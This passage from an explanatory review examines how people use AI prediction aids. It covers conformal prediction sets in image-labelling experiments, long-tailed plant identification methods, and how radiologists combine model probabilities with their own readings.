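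In the last two rows, people shown bad predictions did worse than people shown none. In the third row, the model's top prediction was wrong for every image, and people who saw it scored 16.9%, compared with 23.6% for those without predictions. In the fourth row, the model's top ten labels included the true one for only two of the ten images, and people who saw that list scored 30.1%, compared with 52.2% for those without predictions. The conformal sets contained the true label for nine of the ten images, but with an average of 91 labels to search, people did about as well as those without predictions. The researchers suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions in such cases.

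A developer can't show sets for hard images and top predictions for easy ones, because sorting the images this way requires their true labels. Across the experiment, accuracy was 66% with conformal sets, 64% with the top ten predictions, 63% with the top prediction and 41% with no predictions. But half of the images were hard by design, and three-quarters were corrupted. In a collection of mostly ordinary, easy photographs, the small lead of conformal sets could disappear or reverse.

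The guarantee didn't apply to the corrupted images either, since the calibration set contained only ordinary ones. RAPS kept coverage high by making the sets longer, and the sets for the hard corrupted images in the experiment contained the correct label 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found coverage of around 80% in other selections of corrupted images. A different kind of corruption might lower coverage further, and a user couldn't tell from the sets.

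Participants didn't seem to notice which display helped them most. When asked what they would pay to keep their display for another 16 images, they offered an average of $1.70 for the top prediction, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for the conformal sets. Each display had raised their expected earnings by less than a dollar.

### Making people choose from the set

Participants in both experiments could ignore the model's suggestions. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared a lenient system of this kind with a strict one, in which people had to choose a label from the set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted images with added visual noise into 16 classes. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. People were more accurate with the strict system than with the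 lenient one across the whole range of competitive coverage targets.

Suppose the sets contain the correct label for 90 of 100 images. The strict system guarantees an error on the other ten. With the lenient system, people might find the correct label for three of those ten, but they might also leave the set on five of the 90 images where they would otherwise have chosen correctly, a net loss of two. In the experiment, people using the lenient system correctly labelled fewer images when the set lacked the correct label than they mislabelled when the set contained it.

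When a set contains only one label, the strict system makes the decision itself. Some of its advantage may therefore come from handing easy images to a classifier that is more accurate than the people.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also questioned the habit of fixing coverage at 90% or 95%. A lower target gives shorter sets, which make the choice easier but leave out the correct label more often, so they search for the target at which people label most accurately. With 120 calibration images, there are 120 possible cut-offs. To speed up the search, they assume that a person who picks the correct label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. One answer then gives information about many cut-offs.

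If there are m cut-offs, the total loss while searching grows in proportion to √m with standard methods, but only to √(log m) with their method. For m = 120, √m is about 11 and √(log m) is about 2.2. Nobody can check the assumption for an individual answer, because the same person can't see the same image afresh with two different sets. On average, people were indeed more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy images. The search also requires the true answer after each decision.

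Forcing people to choose from the set is risky for rare classes. In the earlier example, the sets left out the correct label for 25 of the 50 rare cases. A specialist who could recognise all 50 would still get half of them wrong. Searching for the highest average accuracy doesn't prevent this, since those 50 cases are only 5% of the total.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, address cases like the specialist's. They count a system as harmful whenever someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong because of it. Their method keeps how often this happens below a chosen limit. Using human answers from two studies, they found a trade-off between reducing this harm and raising accuracy. Because the limit applies to all cases together, much of the remaining harm could still fall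 on rare classes.

### What should a person do with a set?

A user with no information beyond the model's can decide by comparing a calibrated probability with a threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be. Hullman and colleagues object that there is no similarly obvious way to use a conformal set, because it doesn't show which of its labels are more likely. They describe several strategies people might follow, which can lead to opposite decisions.

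Suppose a doctor sees a photograph of a skin mark and a conformal set, with a stated coverage of 90%, that contains a harmless mole, eczema and melanoma. As before, missing the disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so she should refer the patient to a specialist if the chance of melanoma is above about 9%.

- If she treats the three labels as equally likely and ignores the rest, melanoma has a 33% chance and she refers the patient.
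- If she wants to limit the worst possible loss, she also refers the patient, because a false alarm costs less than a missed melanoma.
- She might instead divide the 90% according to how common the conditions are. If 1% of her patients have melanoma and 80% have one of the other two, melanoma gets 0.9 × 0.01/0.81, or about 1%. She doesn't refer the patient.

The first strategy treats a label that barely made the list the same as the one the model ranked highest. The third ignores whatever evidence led the model to list melanoma for this patient. To do better, the doctor would need to know how often patients with this exact set turn out to have melanoma, which the display doesn't show. Hullman and colleagues show that a user who knew that rate would make the best possible use of the set. Users who follow the other strategies may do worse than someone who sees no set and knows only how common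 each condition is.

People use prediction sets in different ways. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 39% of participants given conformal sets reported looking at the suggestions before judging them. About 23% reported forming their own opinion first and then checking whether it was on the list.

There are also arguments for sets. The data needed to calibrate a probability for every class can grow exponentially with the number of classes, whereas split conformal prediction only has to estimate one cut-off. A set might also remind a busy doctor of a condition she hadn't considered. Hullman and colleagues cite a result that sets are the best form of advice for people who want to limit their worst-case loss, and that goal could suit a rare but deadly disease. But a doctor who pursued it every time a set included melanoma might refer a great many healthy patients.

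Adding a probability to each label in the set might combine the advantages of both, but neither Cresswell and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this. Zhang and colleagues measured how far people's wrong labels were from the right ones in a hierarchy of categories, but neither study weighted errors by how much harm they would do. We therefore can't tell from their results whether sets help when one kind of error is ten times as harmful as another.

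### Groups that benefit less

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran a second preregistered trial to test whether sets help equally with different groups of cases. Their 600 participants identified people's occupations from photographs, identified occupations from short biographies, or recognised emotions in recorded speech. The researchers grouped the photographs by the apparent age of the person shown, and the biographies and recordings by gender.

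One group of participants had no advice. A second saw ordinary conformal sets with a target coverage of 90%. A third saw sets with a separate cut-off for each age or gender group, so that coverage was about equal across those demographic groups, which many researchers had regarded as the fair choice. A fourth saw every label whose probability was above a cut-off, which was chosen so that the lists had a certain average length.

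The researchers calculated how much each kind of set raised the odds of a correct answer for each age or gender group. The table gives the ratio of the largest group benefit to the smallest, so 1 means that all groups benefited equally.

| | Fixed average length | Ordinary conformal | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations from photographs | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupations from biographies | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
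| Emotions from speech | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage widened the gap on all three tasks. On the photographs, the model was 22 points more accurate for its best age group than for its worst. The method needed longer sets to reach the same coverage for the harder groups, and the largest difference in average length between groups rose from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Longer sets help people less. With equal coverage, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for those of older people, though the fall was not statistically significant.

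This evidence is weaker than it looks. A ratio of the largest benefit to the smallest can't be below 1, so random variation alone pushes it up. The researchers report the ratio as a descriptive figure and don't test whether the increases are significant. If equal coverage made no difference, the ratio would still rise on all three tasks by chance about one time in eight.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving all groups sets of similar length instead, but their results don't fully support this. On the biographies, the sets with a fixed average length were almost equally long for men and women (a difference of 0.01 labels), yet the benefit was as unequal as with equal coverage. Sets of equal length would also leave out the correct label more often for the harder groups, which would be especially damaging in a system that makes people choose from the set.

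## Plant identification with more than a thousand species

Many people who use Pl@ntNet, a phone app for identifying plants, couldn't name a species on their own. They upload a photograph, receive a short list of candidate species, and compare their plant with pictures of each. A beginner can often pick the right species from the list, so a prediction set that leaves it out is a serious problem for them. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found that ordinary conformal sets usually omit the correct species when the plant is rare. They proposed several ways to include rare species more often without making the lists too long to read.

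The main data set, Pl@ntNet-300K, covers 1,081 species. The most common have thousands of training photographs and the rarest only a handful. Most of the threatened species are among those with few photographs, and ecologists particularly want records of them. Users' answers can become training data for the next version of the classifier. If a rare species looks much like a common one and the classifier always gives the rare one a low probability, it may never appear on the list of possible species shown to users. Users then keep confirming the common species, and the imbalance in the training data grows.

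### Coverage for the average photograph and the average species

The *class-conditional coverage* of a species y is the chance that the set C(X) for a photograph X contains y when the plant really is y:

CondCov(y) = P(y ∈ C(X) | Y = y)

Marginal coverage averages these figures over photographs, so each species counts in proportion to its prevalence p(y). *Macro-coverage* averages them over species, so each of the K species counts equally:

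Marginal = Σ p(y) × CondCov(y)  Macro = (1/K) × Σ CondCov(y)

In the earlier example, the sets contained the right answer for 875 of 950 common cases and 25 of 50 rare ones. If each group is a single class, marginal coverage is 90%, but macro-coverage is the average of 92% and 50%, or 71%. Macro-coverage can hide failures too, since it can be 90% even if the sets never contain the right answer for a tenth of the species.

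With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal sets on Pl@ntNet-300K averaged only 1.57 species and contained the correct one for 90.7% of the test photographs. Macro-coverage was 52.5%. For each of 421 of the 1,081 species, the sets contained the correct answer for at most half of the photographs. Those species must account for less than a fifth of all test photographs, because the sets missed at least half of their photographs but only 9.3% overall.

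The count of 421 is imprecise because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test photographs. A species with a true coverage of 80% and two test photographs has a 36% chance of at least one miss, and one miss would add it to the count. Ding and colleagues also ran their methods on 330 species with 100 test photographs each. The averages across species showed a similar pattern, but this test left out the 751 species with the fewest photographs.

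### Why class-by-class lists contain 780 species

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each species, using only its own calibration photographs. This guarantees 90% coverage for every species. On Pl@ntNet-300K, it left no species with coverage of 50% or less, but the average list had 780 species.

As before, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, but n is now the number of calibration photographs of one species. With nine photographs, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. With eight, the position is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the threshold must be infinite to keep the guarantee, and the list for every photograph includes that species.

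A user who photographs an oak therefore gets a list with hundreds of unrelated plants. About 750 species have fewer than ten test photographs each, and the calibration set probably has no more, so automatic entries must make up most of the 780 entries on the list. The 100% coverage of those species is worthless, because they would be on the list even if the classifier guessed at random.

A stricter coverage target makes the problem worse. At 95% coverage, a species needs at least 19 calibration photographs to avoid an infinite threshold. In *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) tested a separate threshold for each of the 330 better-represented species. The average list grew from 58 species at a 90% target to 263 at 95%.

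Even a finite threshold may be unreliable. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) also tried class-by-class thresholds on Pl@ntNet-300K. Fewer species fell short of the target coverage than with ordinary sets, but some still did. With nine calibration photographs of a species, its true coverage has about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of being below 80%.

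### Sharing thresholds between similar classes

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) tried to solve the shortage of calibration data by pooling it across classes. Its method, clustered conformal prediction, groups classes whose calibration scores have similar distributions and gives each group one threshold. The guarantee applies to each group as a whole, and extends to every class only if the classes in a group have the same score distribution.

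However, clustering needs enough photographs of a species to estimate its distribution of scores and assign it to a group. Species with too few get the ordinary threshold, which clustering was meant to replace. On Pl@ntNet-300K, clustering produced sets with the same average length as ordinary sets, 1.57, and about 430 species still had coverage at or below half.

### Dividing by prevalence

Ding and colleagues' first method keeps one threshold and changes the score. To see why, suppose 1,000 photographs show two similar species and the classifier can only distinguish smooth leaves from hairy ones.

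| | Common species | Rare species | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth leaves | 870 | 10 | 880 |
| Hairy leaves | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| All | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The common species has a probability of 99% if the leaves are smooth and 67% if they are hairy. Listing it only for smooth leaves covers 870 photographs, which falls short of a 90% target. An ordinary conformal set therefore includes every species with a probability of at least 67%, so every list contains only the common species. Marginal coverage is 95%, but macro-coverage is 50% because the rare species is never listed.

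The same number of labels can be put to better use. Adding either species to the hairy-leaf lists makes 120 lists one label longer. Adding the rare species covers 40 of its 50 photographs and raises its coverage by 80 percentage points, while adding the common species covers 80 of its 950 photographs and raises its coverage by about 8 points. Macro-coverage counts both species equally, so the rare species should be added first.

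In general, adding species y to the lists for photographs like x raises the coverage of y by p(x | y) and the average length by p(x). By Bayes' rule, the gain for each unit of length is

p(x | y) / p(x) = p(y | x) / p(y)

The sets with the highest macro-coverage for a given average length contain the labels for which this ratio is largest. Ding and colleagues prove this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing the best statistical test.

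In the example, the ratio is 0.33/0.05 = 6.7 for the rare species with hairy leaves and 0.99/0.95 = 1.04 for the common species with smooth leaves. The other two ratios are 0.70 and 0.23. The two labels with the highest ratios cover 910 photographs, enough for the 90% target. Each list still has one species, but coverage is now 92% for the common species and 80% for the rare one, which raises macro-coverage from 50% to 86%.

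The true probabilities are unknown, so Ding and colleagues use the classifier's probability for p(y | x) and the species' share of the training photographs for p(y). They call the result *prevalence-adjusted softmax*, or PAS. The rest of the conformal procedure stays the same, so the marginal guarantee of 90% still holds. Correcting a model for equal prevalence involves the same division, so for any one photograph, PAS ranks the species as if all were equally common.

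In the example, a user with a hairy-leaved plant sees only the rare species, although two-thirds of such plants are the common one. Users who trusted these lists would report 80 false sightings of the rare species along with 40 real ones. Adding the common species to the 120 lists would raise the average length to only 1.12 and cover 990 photographs. False sightings matter if ecologists use the reports to monitor an endangered plant, but they barely affect macro-coverage.

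The table gives the results on Pl@ntNet-300K for a target of 90%. The two interpolated methods combine the ordinary and class-by-class thresholds.

| Method | Average length | Species covered at most half the time | Macro-coverage | Marginal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.57 | 421 | 52.5% | 90.7% |
| Clustered | 1.57 | 430 | 51.3% | 88.2% |
| PAS | 2.57 | 180 | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| Interpolated, weight 0.9 | 2.24 | 268 | 67.1% | 90.1% |
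| Interpolated, weight 0.999 | 7.58 | 106 | 85.6% | 90.8% |
| Class-by-class | 780 | 0 | 97.6% | 91.2% |

PAS added one species to the average list and more than halved the number of poorly covered species. A developer could also cover more rare species by raising the target for ordinary sets, but PAS gave higher macro-coverage for the same average list length.

The gain was smaller on iNaturalist-2018, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species of plants and animals. Macro-coverage rose from 84.9% to 87.5%, and the average set grew from 10.9 to 11.3 species. Ordinary sets already covered most of those species fairly well. Imbalance may also explain part of the difference in gains. In the reduced versions with enough test photographs per species, the most common species has 100 times as many photographs as the rarest on Pl@ntNet, but only 10 times as many on iNaturalist.

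PAS can't help much if the classifier barely recognises a species. Coverage rose from 60% to 80% for the vanilla orchid, which had 35 examples, but stayed at zero for *Abeliophyllum distichum*, an endangered shrub with four examples, even though the lists for its photographs averaged six species. These figures are only illustrations because there were so few test photographs.

### Giving endangered species more weight

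Equal weight for every species may not be what a conservationist wants. Ding and colleagues therefore let the developer choose a weight ω(y) for each species, which multiplies the ratio:

ω(y) × p(y | x) / p(y)

By the same proof, choosing the labels with the highest weighted ratios gives the best weighted average coverage for a given list length. The researchers tested this on 33 at-risk species, including some that the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists only as "near threatened" or "lower risk". They gave these species up to 1,000 times the weight of the others. As the weight increased, average coverage of the at-risk species rose and the lists became slightly longer, while coverage of the other species did not visibly change.

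The lists grow only slightly longer, partly because 33 species are only 3% of the total. In the two-species example, a weight of ten would raise the rare species' ratio for smooth leaves from 0.23 to 2.3, above the common species' 1.04. The rare species would then be on every list, and the average length would rise from 1 to 1.88. A developer who gave extra weight to several hundred species could expect much longer lists.

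### Thresholds between the two extremes

Ding and colleagues' second method keeps the softmax score and blends the species' own threshold with the ordinary one:

threshold for y = τ × (own threshold) + (1 − τ) × (ordinary threshold)

The developer chooses the weight τ between 0 and 1. If a species' own threshold is infinite, the method replaces it with 1, the highest possible score. Suppose the ordinary threshold is 0.70, so a species needs a probability of at least 30% to get on a list. With τ = 0.9, a very rare species has a threshold of 0.97, so it needs only 3%. With τ = 0.999, it needs 0.03%.

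With τ = 1, the rare species can be listed even with zero probability, and the average list has 780 species. Just below 1, the average falls to 7.6, because the classifier usually gives unrelated rare species a probability very close to zero. (The study's main text gives the weight for this result as 0.99, but its results table appears to give 0.999.) On iNaturalist, the average falls from 7,430 to 56. The researchers suggest choosing τ by deciding how long the average list may be, which slightly violates the guarantee's assumptions but should work in practice.

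Interpolation has a weaker guarantee than PAS. If α is the accepted error rate, it guarantees marginal coverage of 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target. The blended threshold is never below the smaller of the ordinary threshold and the species' own threshold, so the set can miss the true species only if that species' score exceeds at least one of them. Each of these happens at most 10% of the time, so the set misses the true species at most 20% of the time.

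Coverage can come close to that limit. Suppose 90% of photographs show species A and the other 10% show species B. A's score is 0 in nine out of ten of its photographs and 0.5 in the rest, and B's score is always 1. The ordinary threshold is then 0.5, and the species' own thresholds are 0 for A and 1 for B. Any blend of the two puts A's threshold below 0.5 and B's below 1. The sets therefore miss a tenth of A's photographs and all of B's, so coverage is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Real scores vary more smoothly, and coverage on Pl@ntNet-300K stayed above 90%.

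A more elaborate version, called fuzzy classwise conformal prediction, borrows calibration scores from other species and gives more weight to similar ones. It restores the full 90% guarantee using 5,000 extra held-out photographs, but it did no better than simple interpolation. Matching species by their number of training photographs worked better than matching them by their calibration scores, probably because rare species have too few scores to show which species are similar. Clustered conformal prediction has the same weakness.

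### A guarantee for the average species

PAS tends to raise macro-coverage but doesn't guarantee a particular level. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that guarantee by changing how much each calibration photograph counts. Each of the K species gets a total weight of 1/K, split equally among its photographs, so a photograph of a species with 50 counts a fiftieth as much as the only photograph of another. The threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with a small safety margin added to the 90%. With 330 species, the margin is at most 1/330, or about 0.3 percentage points.

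On the 330 better-represented Pl@ntNet species, the method reached 95% macro-coverage with an average of 4.4 species per list using PAS scores and 9.2 using softmax scores, while class-by-class thresholds needed 263 species per list. The method can also average over genera instead of species, or give extra weight to the rarest species. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the 33 rarest of the 330 species ten times the weight of the others, ordinary sets with softmax scores reached only 65.6% on the weighted measure, while their method reached the 90% target.

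The method would be harder to use on the full collection. It treats a species without calibration photographs as if the sets always missed it, and 105 of the 1,081 species (9.7%) had none in Ding and colleagues' split. At a 90% target, those species use up nearly all of the permitted misses. The sets would need to cover the remaining species 99.8% of the time on average, which would probably make them extremely long. Developers can reduce the weight of such species after counting the photographs, but the guarantee then gives little weight to the species that most need it.

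### Penalising common classes

Liu, Huang and Ong (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, propose making it harder for head classes to get into a set. Their Tail-Aware Conformal Prediction (TACP) adds a penalty to an existing score s:

s_new(x, y) = s(x, y) + λ × h(y) × max(0, rank(y) − k)

Here h(y) is 1 for head classes and 0 for tail classes, and rank(y) is the class's position when the classifier orders all classes from most to least likely. The developer chooses λ and k. With λ = 1 and k = 2, a head class ranked fifth gets a penalty of 3, while a tail class at the same rank gets none. The penalty removes some correct head labels from the sets, so the threshold has to rise to keep marginal coverage at 90%. The higher threshold lets more tail classes into the sets.

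Liu and colleagues tested TACP on a version of ImageNet-LT in which the calibration and test images were long-tailed too. The most common of the 1,000 classes had 25 times as many images as the rarest. The head was the smallest group of classes that together made up half of the cases. The table gives results for the softmax score at a 90% target.

| Method | Coverage gap between head and tail | Average length |
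|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 points | 15.4 |
| One threshold for the head, one for the tail | 2.0 points | 17.2 |
| TACP | 1.2 points | 17.9 |

TACP closed most of the gap, but so did the simpler method of using two thresholds, which also guarantees 90% coverage for each group. The small difference between the two methods may not matter. The test set had 2,453 images, so if about half were in each group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1 point even if true coverage were equal.

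Liu and colleagues also prove that for some value of k, the head classes' lead in coverage over the tail classes is no larger with TACP than with ordinary sets. This result is weak as stated, because if k equals the number of classes, no class gets a penalty and the two methods are identical.

A softer version multiplies the penalty by each class's prevalence instead of dividing the classes into two groups. With the softmax score, it reduced the average gap between each class's coverage and the 90% target from 18.9 to 16.0 percentage points, but the average set grew from 15 labels to 38. With a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely class downwards, the gap fell by a similar amount and the average set size barely changed.

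These gaps are hard to interpret because the test set had only two or three images per class. Even if true coverage were exactly 90% for every class, two test images per class would produce an average gap of about 16 points.

The same experiments confirm the problems with the older methods. Class-by-class sets contained about 943 of the 1,000 labels at a 90% target. At a 95% target, clustered conformal prediction put every class into one leftover group, which made it identical to the ordinary method. Liu and colleagues did not test PAS, and Ding and colleagues did not test TACP, so it isn't clear which would work better on the same data.

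### Simulated users

Longer lists with more rare species help only if users can still find the right species. Ding and colleagues calculated how often simulated users, not real people, would be right on the 330 Pl@ntNet species with enough test photographs and on a similar selection of 857 iNaturalist species.

- The *expert verifier* always picks the right species if it is on the list, however long the list is.
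- The *random guesser* picks any species on the list with equal probability, so a list of four that contains the right one gives a 25% chance of success.
- Mixed users act as the expert with a certain probability and guess otherwise. With a probability of 50%, they would be right 62.5% of the time on that list of four.

Ordinary sets and PAS both worked well for all of these users. Class-by-class lists worked well only for users who nearly always acted as the expert. Compared with ordinary sets, PAS made accuracy more even across species, raising it for the species that users identified worst and lowering it slightly for those they identified best.

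Real users probably differ from all of these simulated users. The expert verifier never gets tired, unlike the people who searched long lists in Zhang and colleagues' labelling experiment. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the effort of searching. The simulated users also always choose a species from the list, so they can't notice that the right one is missing.

The biggest simplification may be that the simulated users identify every species equally well. Beginners may have the most trouble telling a rare species from the common one it resembles, and PAS often has to list such pairs together. If users always pick the more familiar name, adding the rare species won't produce more records of it, but if the rare name attracts them, they may report plants that aren't there. An experiment could measure both errors by giving beginners the same photographs with ordinary and PAS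 lists and counting the missed and false sightings of each rare species.

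## Radiologists, model probabilities and rare diseases

A beginner with a plant app knows less than the classifier about almost every species, so copying its advice is often sensible. Radiologists have years of training and often know things about a patient that a model doesn't. In principle, they could combine that knowledge with the model's probability and do better than either the radiologist or the model alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do.

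### The experiment

The 227 participants were radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They read chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford in four settings: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with a model's probabilities, or all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present. If they hadn't ruled it out, they also decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

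The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and was trained on 224,316 X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of about a dozen findings. Participants studied 50 examples of its output and had to pass a quiz before they started.

In the first of three designs, 159 radiologists read each patient only once. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients in all four settings, with at least two weeks between repeat readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the model and then with it. The last two designs show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when the model's probability is added.

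Most of these findings have no definitive test, so five chest specialists read every case, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with that panel. The main analysis covers two broad findings: abnormalities of the heart and central chest, and airspace opacity (a pale area where something such as fluid or pus may have replaced air in the lung). Their average prevalence was about 15%, so neither is rare.

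### No gain on average

CheXpert ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists could see the model's probabilities, the average distance between their probabilities and the model's fell by 18%. But their average error, the distance between their stated probability and the panel's answer (1 or 0), barely changed. It was 0.226 without the model and rose by 0.003, plus or minus about 0.008, with it. This experiment rules out all but a very small average reduction in error, whereas the income experiment with lay participants was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

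Clinical history reduced the average error by 4%, so radiologists had useful information that the model lacked, while the lay participants mostly had none. The model's probabilities still didn't help the radiologists overall.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists' error fell when the model put the probability of a finding below 20%. Their error and their share of wrong treatment decisions rose when the probability was in the middle of the range, where the model was unsure. Bhatt and colleagues had hoped that these uncertain probabilities would prompt closer checking.

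The error measure is flawed because it can give a lower error to false certainty than to honest doubt. If 30% of a group of patients have a finding, a radiologist who gives each of them 30% has an average error of 0.42, while one who gives each of them 0% has an average error of 0.30. A display that made radiologists more honest about their doubts could therefore look harmful on this measure. But this flaw can't explain the whole result, since wrong decisions also became more common.

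CheXpert's advantage over radiologists also depends on whose opinion counts as the truth. It beat 78% of them when the panel of chest specialists set the standard, but only 43% when the researchers judged everyone by the average opinion of the other participants who had seen the clinical history. The panel is probably the better standard, because participants may share errors that chest specialists don't make.

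### How to combine two opinions of the same image

Suppose 10% of patients have a lung infection, and a particular shadow is nine times as common on their X-rays as on other patients' X-rays. Before anyone looks at a patient's X-ray, the odds of infection are 1 to 9. A radiologist who sees the shadow multiplies the odds by 9 and gets even odds, or 50%. The model detects the same shadow and also gives 50%.

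If the radiologist's judgment and the model's output are both based only on the shadow, the probability is still 50%, because the output adds nothing to what the radiologist has seen. A radiologist who treats the output as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 9 again and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. That would be correct if the second factor of 9 came from an independent source, such as a blood test whose errors were unrelated to the image.

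Most real cases fall between these extremes. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, derive the correct weights for a simple model in which each party's evidence consists of many small clues. Let τ_H and τ_A measure how informative the human's and the AI's evidence is, and let λ be the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The best decision adds up the logarithms of the two strengths of evidence with the weights

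w_H = (τ_H − λτ_A) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A) and w_A = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

If both are equally informative, each weight is 1/(1 + λ). In the infection example, the probability is 90% with no overlap, 68% if half of the model's clues are shared, and 50% if all of them are.

Double counting is a bigger problem for rare conditions. Suppose a radiologist and a model both estimate a 30% chance of disease from the same signs. If the radiologist treats the two estimates as independent, the combined estimate is 62% when the prevalence is 10%, and 95% when the prevalence is 1%. The estimate rises more for the rarer condition because it takes much stronger evidence to get from 1% to 30%, and the radiologist has counted that evidence twice.

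### What the radiologists did

To measure how far people depart from the best combination, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the equation

log-odds with the model = b × (log strength of the model's evidence) + d × (own log-odds without the model)

An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts only what the model's output adds to her own reading. The version of the equation in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the model's evidence and their own fitted clearly better than the versions in which they allow for it. It gave b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. So radiologists seem to wrongly treat the model's evidence as independent of their own, and to give it only about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were.

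The errors partly offset each other. In the infection example, a radiologist with b = 0.26 would raise her estimate from 50% to 64% after seeing the model's estimate of 50%. Her new estimate is too high if the model detected only the shadow she had already seen, and much too low if it detected something new.

Ignoring the overlap can also lead people to revise their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose the model gives 30% instead of 50%. That is above the 10% prevalence, so it looks like evidence of infection, and the radiologist raises her own estimate above 50%. But if the model usually gives 50% to images with this shadow, its 30% may mean that the shadow has a harmless shape, and she should lower her estimate. In the data, when the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, while an ideal reader would have lowered them.

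The researchers used the fitted model to sort the readings by how someone who ignores the overlap would react.

| Reaction when ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in radiologists' error | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too strong | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

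The changes in the radiologists' error, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. The ideal reader's changes add up to −0.077, about a third of the average error. Some of that improvement probably doesn't come from the model, because the ideal reader's probabilities also correct for the radiologists' miscalibration.

It is less certain how strongly radiologists underweight the model. When the researchers replaced the radiologists' stated probabilities with recalibrated ones, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the two weights were nearly equal. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted best.

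Other groups are similarly reluctant to rely on AI. Kong and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.285 for 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The help still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people underweight an AI, in an experiment where it gave recommendations in words instead of probabilities.

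Training people to trust the model more could make them less accurate, because low trust gives some protection against double counting. In Kong and colleagues' theory, a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of someone who ignores the overlap, λ, once λ exceeds 1 − b/2, where b is the weight that person gives the AI. The threshold is 50% for someone who gives the AI full weight and 87% for someone who gives it a weight of 0.26.

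Agarwal and colleagues concluded instead that cases should be divided between radiologists and the model. They calculated who should decide about airspace opacity, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. When a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the model should decide almost every case alone. When it costs a great deal more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the model's probability. This resembles abstention, except that the model still produces a probability, which the system hides from the radiologist. Choosing when to hide it requires knowing how accurate the radiologists, the model and the two together are at each probability the model gives.

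### Radiologists and models on uncommon findings

Some radiologists have argued that people will stay ahead of models on uncommon diseases because people can learn from a few examples. Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*, tested this on 79 findings by comparing the radiologists' unassisted readings from the first experiment with two models. CheXpert covers only 12 of the findings, which account for less than 60% of the positive cases. CheXzero, from 2022, covers all 79. It learned from more than 377,000 X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, so nobody had to label the images for each disease. To assess a finding, it checks whether the image better matches a phrase describing the finding as present or one describing it as absent.

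Many of the findings were so uncommon that ordinary accuracy was useless. For 45 of the 79, the specialists didn't put the probability above 50% for any patient. The researchers therefore measured *concordance*. They took pairs of patients whom the panel had ranked in a certain order and counted how often a radiologist or model ranked them the same way:

C = P(pᵢ > pⱼ | panel's average for i > panel's average for j)

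A tie counts as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Radiologists averaged 0.58 and CheXzero averaged 0.67 across all 79 findings. CheXpert averaged 0.72 on its 12 findings.

Agarwal and colleagues divided those 12 findings by prevalence into three groups of four: below 2%, from 2% to 5.5%, and above 5.5%. CheXpert was significantly worse on the least common group than on the other two. Radiologists also did worse on less common findings, but only modestly. CheXzero's performance depended less on prevalence, and it beat the radiologists in all three groups. They took this as evidence against the idea that humans remain better than AI at identifying rare diseases.

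The way concordance treats ties may explain part of the radiologists' low score. Suppose the panel gives ten patients ten different average probabilities for some rare condition, and only the top patient looks suspicious. A radiologist gives that patient 40% and the other nine 0%. She has identified the only suspicious patient, but 36 of the 45 pairs are ties, which each count as half, so she scores (9 + 18)/45 = 0.60. A model that also ranks that patient first, but gives the nine healthy patients slightly different probabilities in the same order as the panel, scores 1.

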